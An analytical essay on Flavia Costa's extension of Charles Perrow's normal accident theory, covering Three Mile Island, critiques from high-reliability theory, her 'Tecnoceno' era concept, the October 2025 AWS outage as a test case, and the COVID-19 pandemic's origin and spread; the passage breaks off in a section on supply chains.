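# Flavia Costa on normal accidents, technological risk and the COVID-19 pandemic

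## Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Flavia Costa is an Argentine researcher in the philosophy of technology. She holds a post at CONICET, the national research council, and teaches in the seminar on computing and society at the University of Buenos Aires, which she joined as a student assistant in 1994. Later in the 1990s she helped found *Artefacto*, a magazine of essays on technology. In her book *Tecnoceno* (2021), she describes an era of high-risk technologies and uses a theory of industrial accidents that the American sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984 to interpret its disasters. Costa told Osorio, Aulestia Calero and Carrera (2022), in *La historia del humano technités y la historia natural, biológica, cósmica*, that the theory let her treat the COVID-19 pandemic as an accident of that era.

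Perrow (1925–2019) studied organisations. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, he wrote a paper on the organisational side of the accident for the presidential commission that investigated it. He found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, and tried to supply one in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argues there that serious accidents are inevitable in certain systems, however carefully people run them, because of how the parts fit together. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if they are rare, and compares them to death, which happens to each person only once.

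### Complexity and coupling

Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts of the system can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. It grows when unrelated equipment stands close together, when one component serves several processes, or when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article of 2001, Perrow gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. This saves fuel, but if the heat exchanger fails, both stages go wrong and the operators face two sets of symptoms at once. An assembly line, by contrast, is linear, because a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. The difference between the two kinds of system can be small. Piccard (2011),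 in *Book Review*, a detailed summary of the 1984 book for a university course, puts the share of linear interactions at perhaps 90 per cent in accident-prone systems and 99 per cent in others.

A system is tightly coupled when its steps follow one another so quickly and rigidly that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Operators cannot delay the process or change the order of its steps, and they have little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers must build in any buffers beforehand, whereas people can improvise them in a loosely coupled system.

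Crossing the two properties gives four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Post office | University |

When a dam breaks, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university has many unforeseen interactions, which academics even value, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Operators of a nuclear plant may face a failure that they do not understand and have no time to study. A system's position on the chart can also change. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes kept aircraft further apart.

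Perrow therefore distinguishes component-failure accidents from system accidents, his other name for normal accidents. In a component-failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence that engineers had anticipated. In a system accident, several failures, each of which may be trivial on its own, interact in a way that nobody anticipated. System accidents are a small minority even in nuclear power. American plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, according to Piccard. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these concerned accidents, meaning damage to at least a whole subsystem, and that 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 a year, nearly all harmless to the public.

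Perrow applies the term strictly, regardless of a disaster's size. He excludes the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, because he finds large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers in each case. Bhopal, where at least 4,000 people died, did lead him to extend the theory by adding that a catastrophe requires a coincidence of a big release, the right wind and people nearby who have had no warning. The US government counted 17 American releases in twenty years with the potential of Bhopal, but the other conditions did not hold in any of them.

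### Three Mile Island, failure by failure

The reactor had two water circuits. Water in the primary circuit ran through the core under high pressure and carried heat to the steam generators. There the heat boiled water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with a cushion of steam at the top, regulated pressure in the primary circuit.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the secondary circuit stopped, probably because a cupful of water leaked from a purification unit and set off a false control signal. This was a small example of interactive complexity, since no designer had meant a leaking seal in the purifier to stop the pumps. Because the system was tightly coupled, the turbine shut down within two seconds and the reactor within about eight, but radioactive decay kept heating the core.

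The emergency pumps started as they should, but closed valves blocked both of their lines. Maintenance workers had probably left the valves shut two days before. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The two lines looked like independent backups, but a single maintenance routine had apparently disabled both. Hidden links of this kind make a system complex. The reactor's design made the coupling tight. Perrow notes in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other makers' reactors. They boiled dry, and an operator found the closed valves only after eight minutes. The delay made little difference to the final damage, but it took up the operators' attention.

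With the heat trapped, pressure in the primary circuit rose and a relief valve above the pressurizer opened. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes, and some 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the total, escaped. A stuck valve is an ordinary component failure, and valves of this type had failed at least eleven times at other plants. Tight coupling made this failure dangerous. As the pressure fell, the remaining water began to boil, the steam cooled the fuel poorly, and nobody could pause the process to look for the fault.

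The control room had an indicator light for this valve. The utility had installed the light cheaply after an earlier failure, so it showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had moved, and it read "closed". The hot pipe beyond the valve should have been a clue, but the valve had leaked for weeks and the operators had grown used to the heat. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and that a printer ran over an hour and a half behind events. Perrow treats such indirect and muddled information as a mark of complexity.

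High-pressure pumps had begun to pour emergency water into the primary circuit, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, or "go solid", since without its cushion of steam a pressure shock could break pipes. No instrument showed the water level over the core itself. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the staff assumed that a high level in the pressurizer meant the core was covered. In fact, steam forming in the core was pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the tank filled while the core lost water. The reading was complex in Perrow's sense, and tight coupling meant the operators had to act before they could find out what sort of accident they were in. Over half the core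 melted. The containment building held, and the commission reports no detectable health effects.

In his 1981 article, Perrow calls the accident unpreventable. The President's Commission concluded instead that the operators had turned a minor incident into a major one, and that the core would have survived the stuck valve if they had left the emergency water running. It also found that the same valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, that operators there had made the same mistake, and that engineers had warned the manufacturer and the regulator in writing. These written warnings make it hard for Perrow to call the interaction unanticipated. He replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. The regulator received some 2,000 event reports a year, and some of the manufacturer's experts shared the fear of going solid. New instructions issued after the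 accident proved dangerous at another plant and had to be changed back to something close to the old ones. By 2001 Perrow had softened his position. He granted that the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, and based his argument on the claim that one would have happened eventually even if it had.

### Why more safeguards may not help

The usual remedy is to add backups and alarms. Perrow thinks this can make matters worse, since each device is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium sheet tore loose at the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. A safety committee had insisted on the sheet, which did not appear on the blueprints. Perrow classes this as a component-failure accident, although a safety device started it. The updated edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* adds the case of Chernobyl,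 where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The political scientist Scott Sagan has extended the argument to human behaviour. Areosa (2012) reports in *O contributo das ciências sociais para a análise de acidentes maiores* that Sagan holds that staff watch less closely when they know a backup exists, and that managers who trust the backups push for more output.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the MIT engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept this account of redundancy but think Perrow is too pessimistic. They argue that redundancy is one of the poorest ways to make a system safe. Designers can also replace a hazardous material or remove unnecessary links, and a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Perrow also recommends decoupling.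 For instance, he sees no engineering reason to keep pools of spent fuel on top of reactors.

Perrow is more pessimistic about management. When small failures interact in unexpected ways, only the operators near the equipment can work out what is happening, and they need the freedom to act. When each step affects the next within seconds, a local improvisation can cause damage elsewhere, so someone with a view of the whole system has to decide, mostly through procedures written in advance. Complexity therefore calls for decentralised control, while tight coupling calls for centralised control. A nuclear plant needs both, which Perrow considers difficult and perhaps impossible. He found that risky systems usually erred towards centralised control, which lets managers keep power, as they prefer.

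### Victims and verdicts

Perrow divides the victims of accidents into four groups. First-party victims run the system. Second-party victims use it or work around it without controlling it, such as a ship's passengers or a driver delivering to a chemical plant. Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people on the ground where an airliner crashes. Fourth-party victims are foetuses and future generations, whom radiation or toxic chemicals may harm long after the event. Perrow excludes routine pollution because it is not an accident. Operators are paid and passengers have more or less chosen to travel, but future generations carry much of the burden and get none of the benefit. He regards the risks to them as the least bearable.

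Perrow decides what policy to recommend for each technology by weighing its potential for catastrophe against the cost of its alternatives. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would restrict some marine transport and research on DNA, which society can hardly do without but could make safer with considerable effort. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

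Perrow places chemical plants in that last group because replacing them would cost so much, even though they share a cell with nuclear plants in his chart. His verdicts therefore depend on more than the theory of accidents, and a reader could accept the theory but estimate the cost of giving up nuclear power differently. The Bhopal disaster happened in the year the book came out, and by 2001 Perrow was naming chemical plants alongside nuclear ones as candidates for smaller operations, removal from populated areas and, in some cases, closure.

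### The high-reliability objection

The longest-running challenge to Perrow's theory came from Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied air traffic control, electricity grids, nuclear power plants and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations, and asked why they had so few accidents despite handling dangerous technology. Areosa lists the four conditions they arrived at: everyone agrees on safety as well as performance; the organisation keeps a strong culture of responsibility, with central control in ordinary times and local control in a crisis; staff report errors at once and learn from them; and there is redundancy everywhere. Switching between central and local control directly answers Perrow's dilemma, since the organisation need not be centralised and decentralised at the same time. It would not have been enough at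 Three Mile Island, where the operators could control the pumps but did not know the true state of the core.

In 1993, Sagan tested the two theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found that high-reliability theory explained them less well than Perrow's. Decision-makers worked with limited knowledge in confused conditions, and military units protected their own interests, so lessons often went unlearned. Perrow used both points as further reasons why accidents in such systems are inevitable.

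Dulac and colleagues add that the Berkeley cases were not a fair test of Perrow's theory, because air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft well apart, and a carrier in peacetime can delay its flights. The Berkeley researchers also wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which almost rules out interactive complexity. On this reading, the good safety records support Perrow. The argument is persuasive for carriers and air traffic control, but less so for the nuclear plants on Areosa's list, which belong in Perrow's most dangerous category.

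The later record does not settle whether Perrow's theory is right. In 1981 he gave the nuclear industry "another five or ten years of grace". Three Mile Island is still the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power, and Chernobyl, which was far worse, does not count as a system accident by his definition. After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) repeated that normal accidents will inevitably occur in complex, tightly coupled systems. Because the theory predicts accidents that are inevitable but rare, a few decades of operation can hardly refute it, which protects the theory but also makes it hard to test.

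Many people feared that computers storing the year as two digits would fail together on 1 January 2000 and bring down banks, power stations and traffic systems. Repairs prevented much of this, and the failures that did occur stayed isolated. Perrow corrected his earlier view and concluded that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought. He wrote that his theory fits single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, while the connections between systems may form a looser web with many alternative paths. Costa extends the theory to a whole society, so she has to address this limit.

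Jean-Christophe Le Coze, a French researcher on industrial safety, has more recently reworked Perrow's theory. In *O acidente “normal” na era das redes*, the last chapter of a book published in French in 2016 and in Portuguese in 2023, he argues that the safety models of the 1980s suit the companies of that decade, which have since become global networks. His main example is the oil company BP, and he bases his new version of the normal accident on what he calls the "multiplication of entities". Le Coze still considers accidents normal, but he puts less emphasis on technical equipment as the cause. Companies run risky systems under financial and competitive pressure, managers and operators have to adapt amid uncertainty, nobody can see the whole system, and the limits of safe operation are probably vaguer than the people in charge admit.

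## How Costa extends the accident to a whole era

Le Coze extended the idea of the normal accident from the single plant to the global company, and Costa extends it to a period of history. Tecnoceno, or Technocene, is her name for the era since about 1950, in which technologies of very high intensity and risk have enabled humans to act on the scale of the whole Earth. In her book's definition, quoted by Pugliese (2022) in *El malestar digital en la cultura*, she stresses that people leave behind traces that will endanger future generations of humans and other species for thousands of years.

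### From technologies to traces to accidents

Costa's argument begins with graphs by the chemist Will Steffen and his team, which plot human activity (population, energy use, foreign investment) and the state of the planet (carbon dioxide, ocean acidity, loss of tropical forest) from 1750 to 2010. Nearly all the curves climb steeply after 1950. In *Tecnoceno*, a later essay with the same title as her book, Costa connects this growth with the release of very intense and dangerous energies. She names the nuclear, petrochemical and biotechnology industries, and adds infocommunication technologies, her term for networks, data systems, platforms and AI. She calls the change a leap in scale because human action now affects both the whole planet and life at the molecular level.

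Costa grants that these technologies let more people live longer and consume more. They also left traces in soils, air, water and living things, and some of these have crossed, or are about to cross, thresholds beyond which nobody can restore the earlier state. Her favourite example is the radioactive material that geologists have found in sediments around the world. She wrongly attributes this material to civil nuclear tests, although most of it came from weapons exploded in the atmosphere. She also expects caesium-137 and americium-241 to last for hundreds of thousands of years, but their half-lives are about 30 and 430 years. Plutonium-239, with a half-life of 24,000 years, would be a much better example.

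Pugliese quotes Costa as writing that normal accidents are "inseparable from the productivity of the system", so a society that keeps expanding such technologies should expect large accidents as part of its ordinary working. In Costa and Santorcuato's interview *¿Cómo hacemos de las ruinas el hogar?* (2024), she describes these accidents as transversal because dealing with them takes several kinds of expertise, general because they spread over whole regions, and multiscalar because they affect everything from the household to international relations. She also borrows Perrow's category of fourth-party victims, meaning people not yet born.

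The step from traces to accidents is the weakest in the argument. People exploded the bombs on purpose, and they burn coal and oil on purpose too. *Book Review* points out that Perrow leaves out the effects of fossil fuels because they are diffuse and happen by design. The sediments show how powerful the technologies of the 1950s were, but not how such technologies fail, and Costa depends entirely on Perrow for that.

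### Why "Tecnoceno"

Costa credits the word "Technocene" to the philosophers Peter Sloterdijk and Jean-Luc Nancy, who suggested it in 2015; the anthropologist Alf Hornborg, who used it the same year; and the sociologist Hermínio Martins, who took it up soon afterwards. She told Osorio and colleagues that Sloterdijk had said one should speak of a "Eurocene", or of a "Technocene" that Europeans began.

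She uses "Tecnoceno" as a more specific term for the Anthropocene, the geological epoch of human influence that the chemist Paul Crutzen and the ecologist Eugene Stoermer proposed in 2000. "Anthropocene" refers to the human species in general, whereas "Tecnoceno" points to particular technologies on which people can act. It joins environmental questions to technological ones, so the analysis does not centre on humans alone. It also includes infocommunication technologies, which she thinks the environmental debate had neglected as "soft". Its starting date matches the one for the Anthropocene, around 1950, that a working group of geologists endorsed in 2019 by 29 votes to 4. Crutzen and Stoermer had chosen the Industrial Revolution.

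In 2024 the International Union of Geological Sciences declined to recognise the Anthropocene as a formal epoch. Costa answered that social scientists do not depend on that decision, because the evidence of human impact stands either way. She added that the decision would not be final, since the proposal's supporters were contesting it. The decision leaves the evidence intact, but it weakens agreement with the geologists as a reason for choosing her term.

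Other writers, among them Jason Moore and the Argentine sociologist Maristella Svampa, prefer "Capitalocene" and trace the damage to capitalist social relations. Costa doesn't see this as a rival to her own term. Both terms narrow the Anthropocene to something that people can change, and she told Santorcuato that her colleagues should focus on the problem and not on who is right. This is a sensible way to divide up research, but it leaves open which cause matters more, and anyone choosing between redesigning a chemical plant and changing who owns it would want to know that.

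### Beck, Virilio and Anders

Perrow wrote about individual systems, so Costa needs other authors for her claim about an era. Much of that claim comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's account of the risk society, a modernity whose main dangers arise from its own industry and science and cannot be calculated or controlled. Costa adopts his phrase in her essay when she writes that the dangers of the Tecnoceno are, for the first time in history, "not calculable and not controllable".

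Costa takes up the French theorist Paul Virilio's idea that whoever invents a technology also invents its accident. The train brought derailments, the aeroplane brought air crashes, and nuclear energy brought uncontrolled releases of radiation. Costa turns this idea into a research programme she calls a philosophy of the accident, which studies technologies through the incidents and accidents they can cause. She wants it to help prevent harm and to start public arguments about technologies that are opaque or that governments treat as matters of security.

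Virilio and Perrow are harder to combine than this suggests, because Virilio holds that every invention brings its own accident, while Perrow holds that normal accidents occur only in systems whose parts are arranged in certain ways. Perrow classes railways as a linear system, so a derailment will usually be a component-failure accident, which better maintenance can prevent. Virilio's maxim is a reason to ask how a new technology can fail, but not to think that the failure is inevitable.

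The philosopher Günther Anders called us, the people of the atomic age, "inverted utopians" because we cannot imagine what we are already producing, whereas ordinary utopians cannot produce what they imagine. Costa uses the passage as an epigraph to her book. In *Tecnoceno*, a review of the book, Flores Campos (2023) complains that such an important author appears nowhere else in it. The complaint is fair, although Anders was part of Costa's work before the book, as her magazine *Artefacto* had published his theses on the atomic age. She also returned to the idea with Osorio and colleagues, saying that our thinking now lags behind our capacity to act. If Anders is right, people will tend to miss the accidents they are preparing.

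### Foreseeable but incalculable

Costa's sources seem to disagree about whether accidents can be foreseen. Flores Campos quotes the book's definition of a normal accident as a large, disruptive event, "at the same time foreseeable and inevitable". But Beck describes dangers that cannot be calculated, and Anders describes utopians who cannot imagine what they make. Penchansky (2023), in *Tecnoceno. Algoritmos, biohackers y nuevas formas de vida*, tries to reconcile these views by describing the accidents as unexpected but not unforeseeable, which would allow people to reduce the risk. More precisely, people can foresee the kind of accident but not when it will happen or how it will unfold.

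Perrow's text supports this reading. In the 1999 edition of his book, quoted in the blog post *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), he writes that "normal" is "not a statement of frequency" and that the people in charge often cannot understand the interactions for some critical period while they are happening. Someone could therefore have predicted in 1978 that some reactor would have an accident of this type without knowing that it would involve a leaking seal and a stuck valve.

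Beck's word "incalculable" fits only some of the technologies on Costa's list. It suits nuclear power, where serious accidents are so rare that nobody can check an estimate of the risk against experience. Before Three Mile Island, the official Rasmussen study had used probabilistic risk analysis, which multiplies the chances of separate failures, and had found a core melt virtually impossible. After the accident, Perrow thought the public could reasonably doubt the experts and wonder whether this was the first of many accidents rather than the one to expect in three hundred years. Perrow's chart puts aircraft in the same cell as nuclear plants, as both complex and tightly coupled, but planes crash often enough for people to keep statistics. Perrow even gives an accident rate for Africa 26 times that of the United States. Complexity and tight coupling therefore do not make a danger incalculable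 on their own, and rarity also matters a great deal.

The year-2000 computer problem raises the opposite difficulty for this reading, because everybody knew the kind of failure and the exact date, and repairs largely prevented it. "Inevitable" must then mean inevitable as long as the system keeps its form, which is close to Perrow's own qualification, "given the system characteristics". That meaning is consistent with the end of Costa's book, where she calls for people to prevent the next normal accidents, those of AI. But it also makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong, since the forecast gives the kind of accident without a date and no longer applies if anyone changes the system.

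### Chernobyl, the financial crisis and the Amazon fires

According to Penchansky, Costa places the pandemic in a series with the Chernobyl explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Amazon fires. Flores Campos describes the series as one of normal accidents. The list will seem strange to readers who know the term from Perrow.

Perrow, who reviews Chernobyl in the afterword to his 1999 edition, does not count it as a system accident. The staff had disabled most of the emergency shutdown systems to run a test. Costa is not alone in reading the disaster differently. In 2000, a reviewer of the new edition wrote in *Technology Review* that Chernobyl and the other great disasters of the 1980s had borne out Perrow's warnings "perfectly".

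Perrow disagreed with scholars who used his theory to explain the financial crisis, even though the crisis looks like a better candidate. In 2001 he had named global financial markets as a possible new entry among risky systems. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he accepts that the financial system was evidently complex and coupled, but he blames the crisis on key agents who knew what great risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and society.

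The Amazon fires fit Perrow's account worst of all. People light most of them deliberately, to clear land for cattle and crops. A fire may spread further than anyone intended, especially in a drought, but there is no industrial plant whose small failures combine to defeat its safeguards. The fires are closer to the harms by design that Perrow leaves out.

Applying the term to all these events blurs Perrow's practical distinction. If negligence or greed caused a disaster, regulators can punish it and managers can do better, but if the system itself is at fault, people have to redesign it or give it up. Calling the crash of 2008 "normal" risks excusing the bankers. The wider term also tends to obscure Perrow's separate explanation for avoidable disasters, which includes pressure for output, investigations that blame the operators and spare the management, and what he calls the socialisation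 of risk. For example, a large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by preventing losses. It cut back its property inspectors and took on riskier properties, and the public bore the cost of the extra fires and explosions. This explanation seems to fit 2008 far better than unforeseeable interactions do.

Penchansky reports that Costa blames political and economic decisions for the concentration of wealth, the lack of basic services and the destruction of ecosystems, so she does not excuse anyone. The wider term lets her see the conditions that investigators would take for granted if they studied a reactor, a bank and a forest separately.

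Perrow gives Costa a precedent for looking beyond the single plant. After dioxins contaminated an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York, the sociologist Lee Clarke watched public and private organisations fight over the cause, the risk and the clean-up. The contamination was a simple component-failure accident, but the organisations interacted in such complex ways that their response failed too. Perrow concluded that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident. An era is much broader than a field of organisations, however, and Costa's series groups disasters by the period that produced them. She would need a separate argument to show that they share a mechanism.

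### A test: the cloud outage of October 2025

Costa's most distinctive claim is that infocommunication technologies are high-risk systems. She calls them "soft" because they shape what people think and feel, and also "hard" because they form the infrastructure of finance, logistics and transport. The claim about infrastructure could be tested against a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, though this example is not Costa's.

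The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region, which InfoQ (2025) calls the company's most popular. Other computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system, a directory that turns names into numerical addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*, two kinds of program keep the directory up to date. A Planner makes plans for which machines should receive traffic, and an Enactor writes these plans into the directory. Three Enactors run independently for resilience.

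Late on 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in force. Meanwhile the Planner issued many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest and began to delete the old ones. At that moment the slow Enactor wrote its outdated plan over the new one. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the clean-up deleted this plan as well, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

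Engineers had found the fault by 12:38 a.m. and restored the directory by 2:25, but the outage went on for almost twelve more hours because other systems had gone wrong in the meantime. The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a short-term lease on each one and needs DynamoDB to maintain the leases. Many had lapsed by the time DynamoDB came back. The program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before it could finish, and the retries piled up. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and admits that it had no established recovery procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and the leases were back by 5:28.

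By then a backlog of network settings had built up, and new servers were starting without working connections. Automatic health checks tested some of them too early, so the load balancers, which distribute traffic, kept removing equipment and restoring it. The extra load slowed the checks and triggered a safety mechanism that removed working capacity. Engineers switched the mechanism off at 9:36. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m.

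Customer support also failed. The support centre moved to another region as planned, and its designers had set it to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system gave incorrect responses that locked out legitimate customers. Outside Amazon, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

This failure is much closer to Perrow's model than Chernobyl is. The original defect was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order, and it arose between programs that AWS had duplicated for safety. The leases collapsed later, after the directory was working again. A strict reader could object that programmers know race conditions well and that a second check would have caught this one, but that objection applies only to the original defect.

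The case also supports the idea that people can foresee the kind of accident but not the path it will take. In September 2015, a brief network problem had disrupted the same database service in the same part of the country and affected Netflix, as Darrow (2015) reported in *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* records that other AWS services were also affected. Given that history, a customer could expect another database fault to spread, but hardly anyone could have foreseen a slow Enactor.

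The outage leaves open whether the cloud is a high-risk system. AWS reports errors and delays but mentions no injuries. Servers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach them, which fits Perrow's picture of a loose web with alternative paths. But the regions also had hidden dependencies. For about an hour and a half, some users of a data-analysis service could not run queries in any AWS region because a defect made the software contact servers in Virginia. The outage shows that infocommunication systems can have normal accidents, but to rank them with reactors and chemical plants, Costa would also have to show that such an accident can cause harm on a comparable scale.

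## The pandemic as a normal accident

Costa first tried out Perrow's idea on the COVID-19 pandemic, for which there is no log like the one that let engineers reconstruct the AWS outage minute by minute. In April 2020, a month after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the pandemic, *Anfibia*, the magazine of the National University of San Martín, asked her how to think about the state of exception that the quarantine had created. Her answer, "La pandemia como 'accidente normal'", came out on 23 April, according to Vilardo (2022) in *Apuntes para que la próxima tormenta no nos sorprenda*. In *Teoría del accidente*, Lerman (2022) remembers it as one of the first texts to give frightened readers words for what was happening, especially the parts that were not medical.

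The article led to the book *Tecnoceno*, though only part of the book is about the pandemic. Costa told Osorio and colleagues that two of the three central chapters came out of research she did between 2017 and 2019, and that the third reworks a chapter of her 2010 doctoral thesis. She wrote only the prologue and the epilogue during the pandemic.

### From a connected world to a pandemic

Costa starts from Perrow's premise that accidents are inherent in complex, tightly coupled systems, and applies it to the planet's whole technical apparatus. In Lerman's summary, airports, undersea cables, power stations and genetic laboratories now work so fast and with such powerful energies that a minor fault can cause incalculable damage. On this view, the pandemic can look like a normal accident of a world with unprecedented connections, technology-intensive food production and distribution, and complicated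 biomedical experiments.

Costa adds social causes. Flores Campos lists population growth, especially in cities, enormous inequality of resources, and the human invasion of wild habitats, which helps new viruses pass from animals to people. Fast transport then carries the infection everywhere. Costa concludes that the pandemic was a symptom of the leap in scale. In a later essay, *Los desafíos del shock de virtualización*, Costa calls the pandemic the sign of a transformation that had been maturing since the mid-twentieth century, and plays down the idea that it was unforeseen.

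The pandemic could, however, be a symptom of a changed world without being a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The reviewers list background conditions, but no sequence of failures like the leaking seal, closed valves and misleading light at Three Mile Island. Whether Perrow's two conditions hold also depends on the part of the pandemic considered, with quite different results for the origin of the virus, its spread, and the failure of supplies and hospitals.

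### Where the virus came from

In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work done and the safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

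If the virus came from animals, its origin has a little of Perrow's interactive complexity. Live animals of several species crowd together in a city market, much as unrelated pieces of equipment stand too close together in a plant, and large bats in parts of Asia now live near big cities. But no component failed, because a virus that infects a new host is not a broken part, and no operators were running a process. The coupling was also loose, because one human infection does not have to lead to others. Many animal viruses that infect a person spread no further.

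A critic can therefore say that the virus was a shock from outside the system, not a product of it. Costa's best reply is that people encounter unknown viruses more often when they clear forests and trade in wild animals, so the shock does not come entirely from outside. This seems right, but it explains why such infections become more frequent, while Perrow's theory is about how failures combine. One could also compare the virus to the tsunami at Fukushima, which no engineer caused but which set off failures that depended on the plant's design. That comparison works, but only if the normal accident is what followed the virus rather than the virus itself.

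A laboratory leak would fit the theory better, since a laboratory has staff, procedures and barriers, and Perrow did want to restrict research on DNA. The Argentine accident analyst Alejandro Covello leans towards this explanation. In *Investigación de eventos excepcionales*, Covello (2023) extends Virilio's maxim by writing that whoever invents gain of function in lethal viruses also invents an unknown pandemic. Gain-of-function experiments make viruses more infectious or more dangerous. Even a proven leak might be a simple component-failure accident, though, such as a torn glove, and nobody could tell without the laboratories' records. The place of biomedical work in Costa's connected system also depends on the virus's origin, which is unresolved. If the source was a market, biomedical research did not start the pandemic, and its main contribution was the vaccines.

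### How it spread

The case for tight coupling is much stronger here. According to *Lecciones Aprendidas en el Sistema de Transporte Argentino*, a report by Covello, Luna Dobruskin and Pierini for Argentina's transport safety board, doctors in Wuhan identified an unusual pneumonia on 31 December 2019. By 11 March 2020, 71 days later, 114 countries had recorded more than 118,000 cases and 4,291 deaths. Argentina had registered its first case on 3 March, in a passenger who had flown in from Italy. Ramonet (2020), citing the newspaper *El País*, notes that at the beginning of April only nine countries, most of them archipelagos, still reported no cases. The board's report repeats a comparison from Costa's book that the Black Death took four years to get from Asia to Europe, whereas the new virus crossed the world in days.

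Air travel was only part of the reason the virus spread so fast. The same report puts its rate of contagion at two to three times that of H1N1 influenza, so it would have spread faster than that flu even with the same air traffic.

Interactive complexity is harder to find. Infected passengers carried the virus along air routes, as planners had expected. In 2005 the WHO, with bird flu in mind, had forecast that a fully transmissible pandemic virus would spread around the world in three months. An event that follows a forecast so closely belongs near the dam in Perrow's chart, where people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. Officials did face some confusion like that at Three Mile Island, because people without symptoms infected others and tests were scarce, so case counts lagged well behind infections. But they knew how the parts of the transport system were connected, and what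 they didn't know was mostly about the new virus.

Governments could also loosen the coupling. New Zealand closed its border to foreigners in March 2020 and had no known active cases by 8 June. Other governments grounded flights and kept people at home. Perrow associates such improvised buffers with loosely coupled systems, although he did not have measures this expensive in mind.

The Uruguayan historian José Rilla (2020) raises a more basic difficulty in *La insoportable levedad del Coronavirus*, an essay for the journal *Estudios*. He does not name Costa, but he disputes the general habit of blaming the pandemic on global capitalism. He argues that globalisation has been under way for at least 500 years and that one cannot match each of its phases with a pandemic. He traces the influenza of 1918 to Kansas and denies that capitalist markets caused it. He also notes that ships brought smallpox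 to the Americas in the sixteenth century and the vaccine in the nineteenth. Rilla recognises the old belief in the anger of the gods in the talk of a misfortune that humanity has earned by treating nature badly.

Rilla makes one concession that helps Costa. He accepts that capitalism played a part in the 1918 pandemic if the word means only the capacity to move more goods and people. Costa needs that traffic to explain how quickly the disease spread. She does not have to claim that pandemics are new, since the Black Death also followed trade routes, which the Mongols had reopened.

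However, her choice of comparison makes her case look stronger than it is. The 1918 influenza spread around the world within months by steamship and railway, without airliners or computers, and killed tens of millions of people. The spread of COVID-19 in 2020 therefore looks like an acceleration of something already fast, and it gives little support to the idea that a new era began in 1950.

Rilla, writing roughly five months into the pandemic, thought the disease was mild and less deadly than several epidemics of the later twentieth century. He was badly wrong, and the WHO later estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. The mistake does not undermine his argument about causes, which does not depend on the disease being mild.

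### Supplies, hospitals and the warnings of 2005

Perrow's conditions fit the supply chains best. Costa counts just-in-time production among the things that infocommunication technologies made possible. A company that produces this way keeps little stock and relies on parts arriving when it needs them, so it has given up the slack that would make the system less tightly coupled. A hospital that runs out of masks can normally buy from another supplier, but in the spring of 2020 every hospital was short at once, and many of the alternative suppliers depended on the same few factories. Governments then restricted exports to protect their own patients, which caused shortages in other countries.

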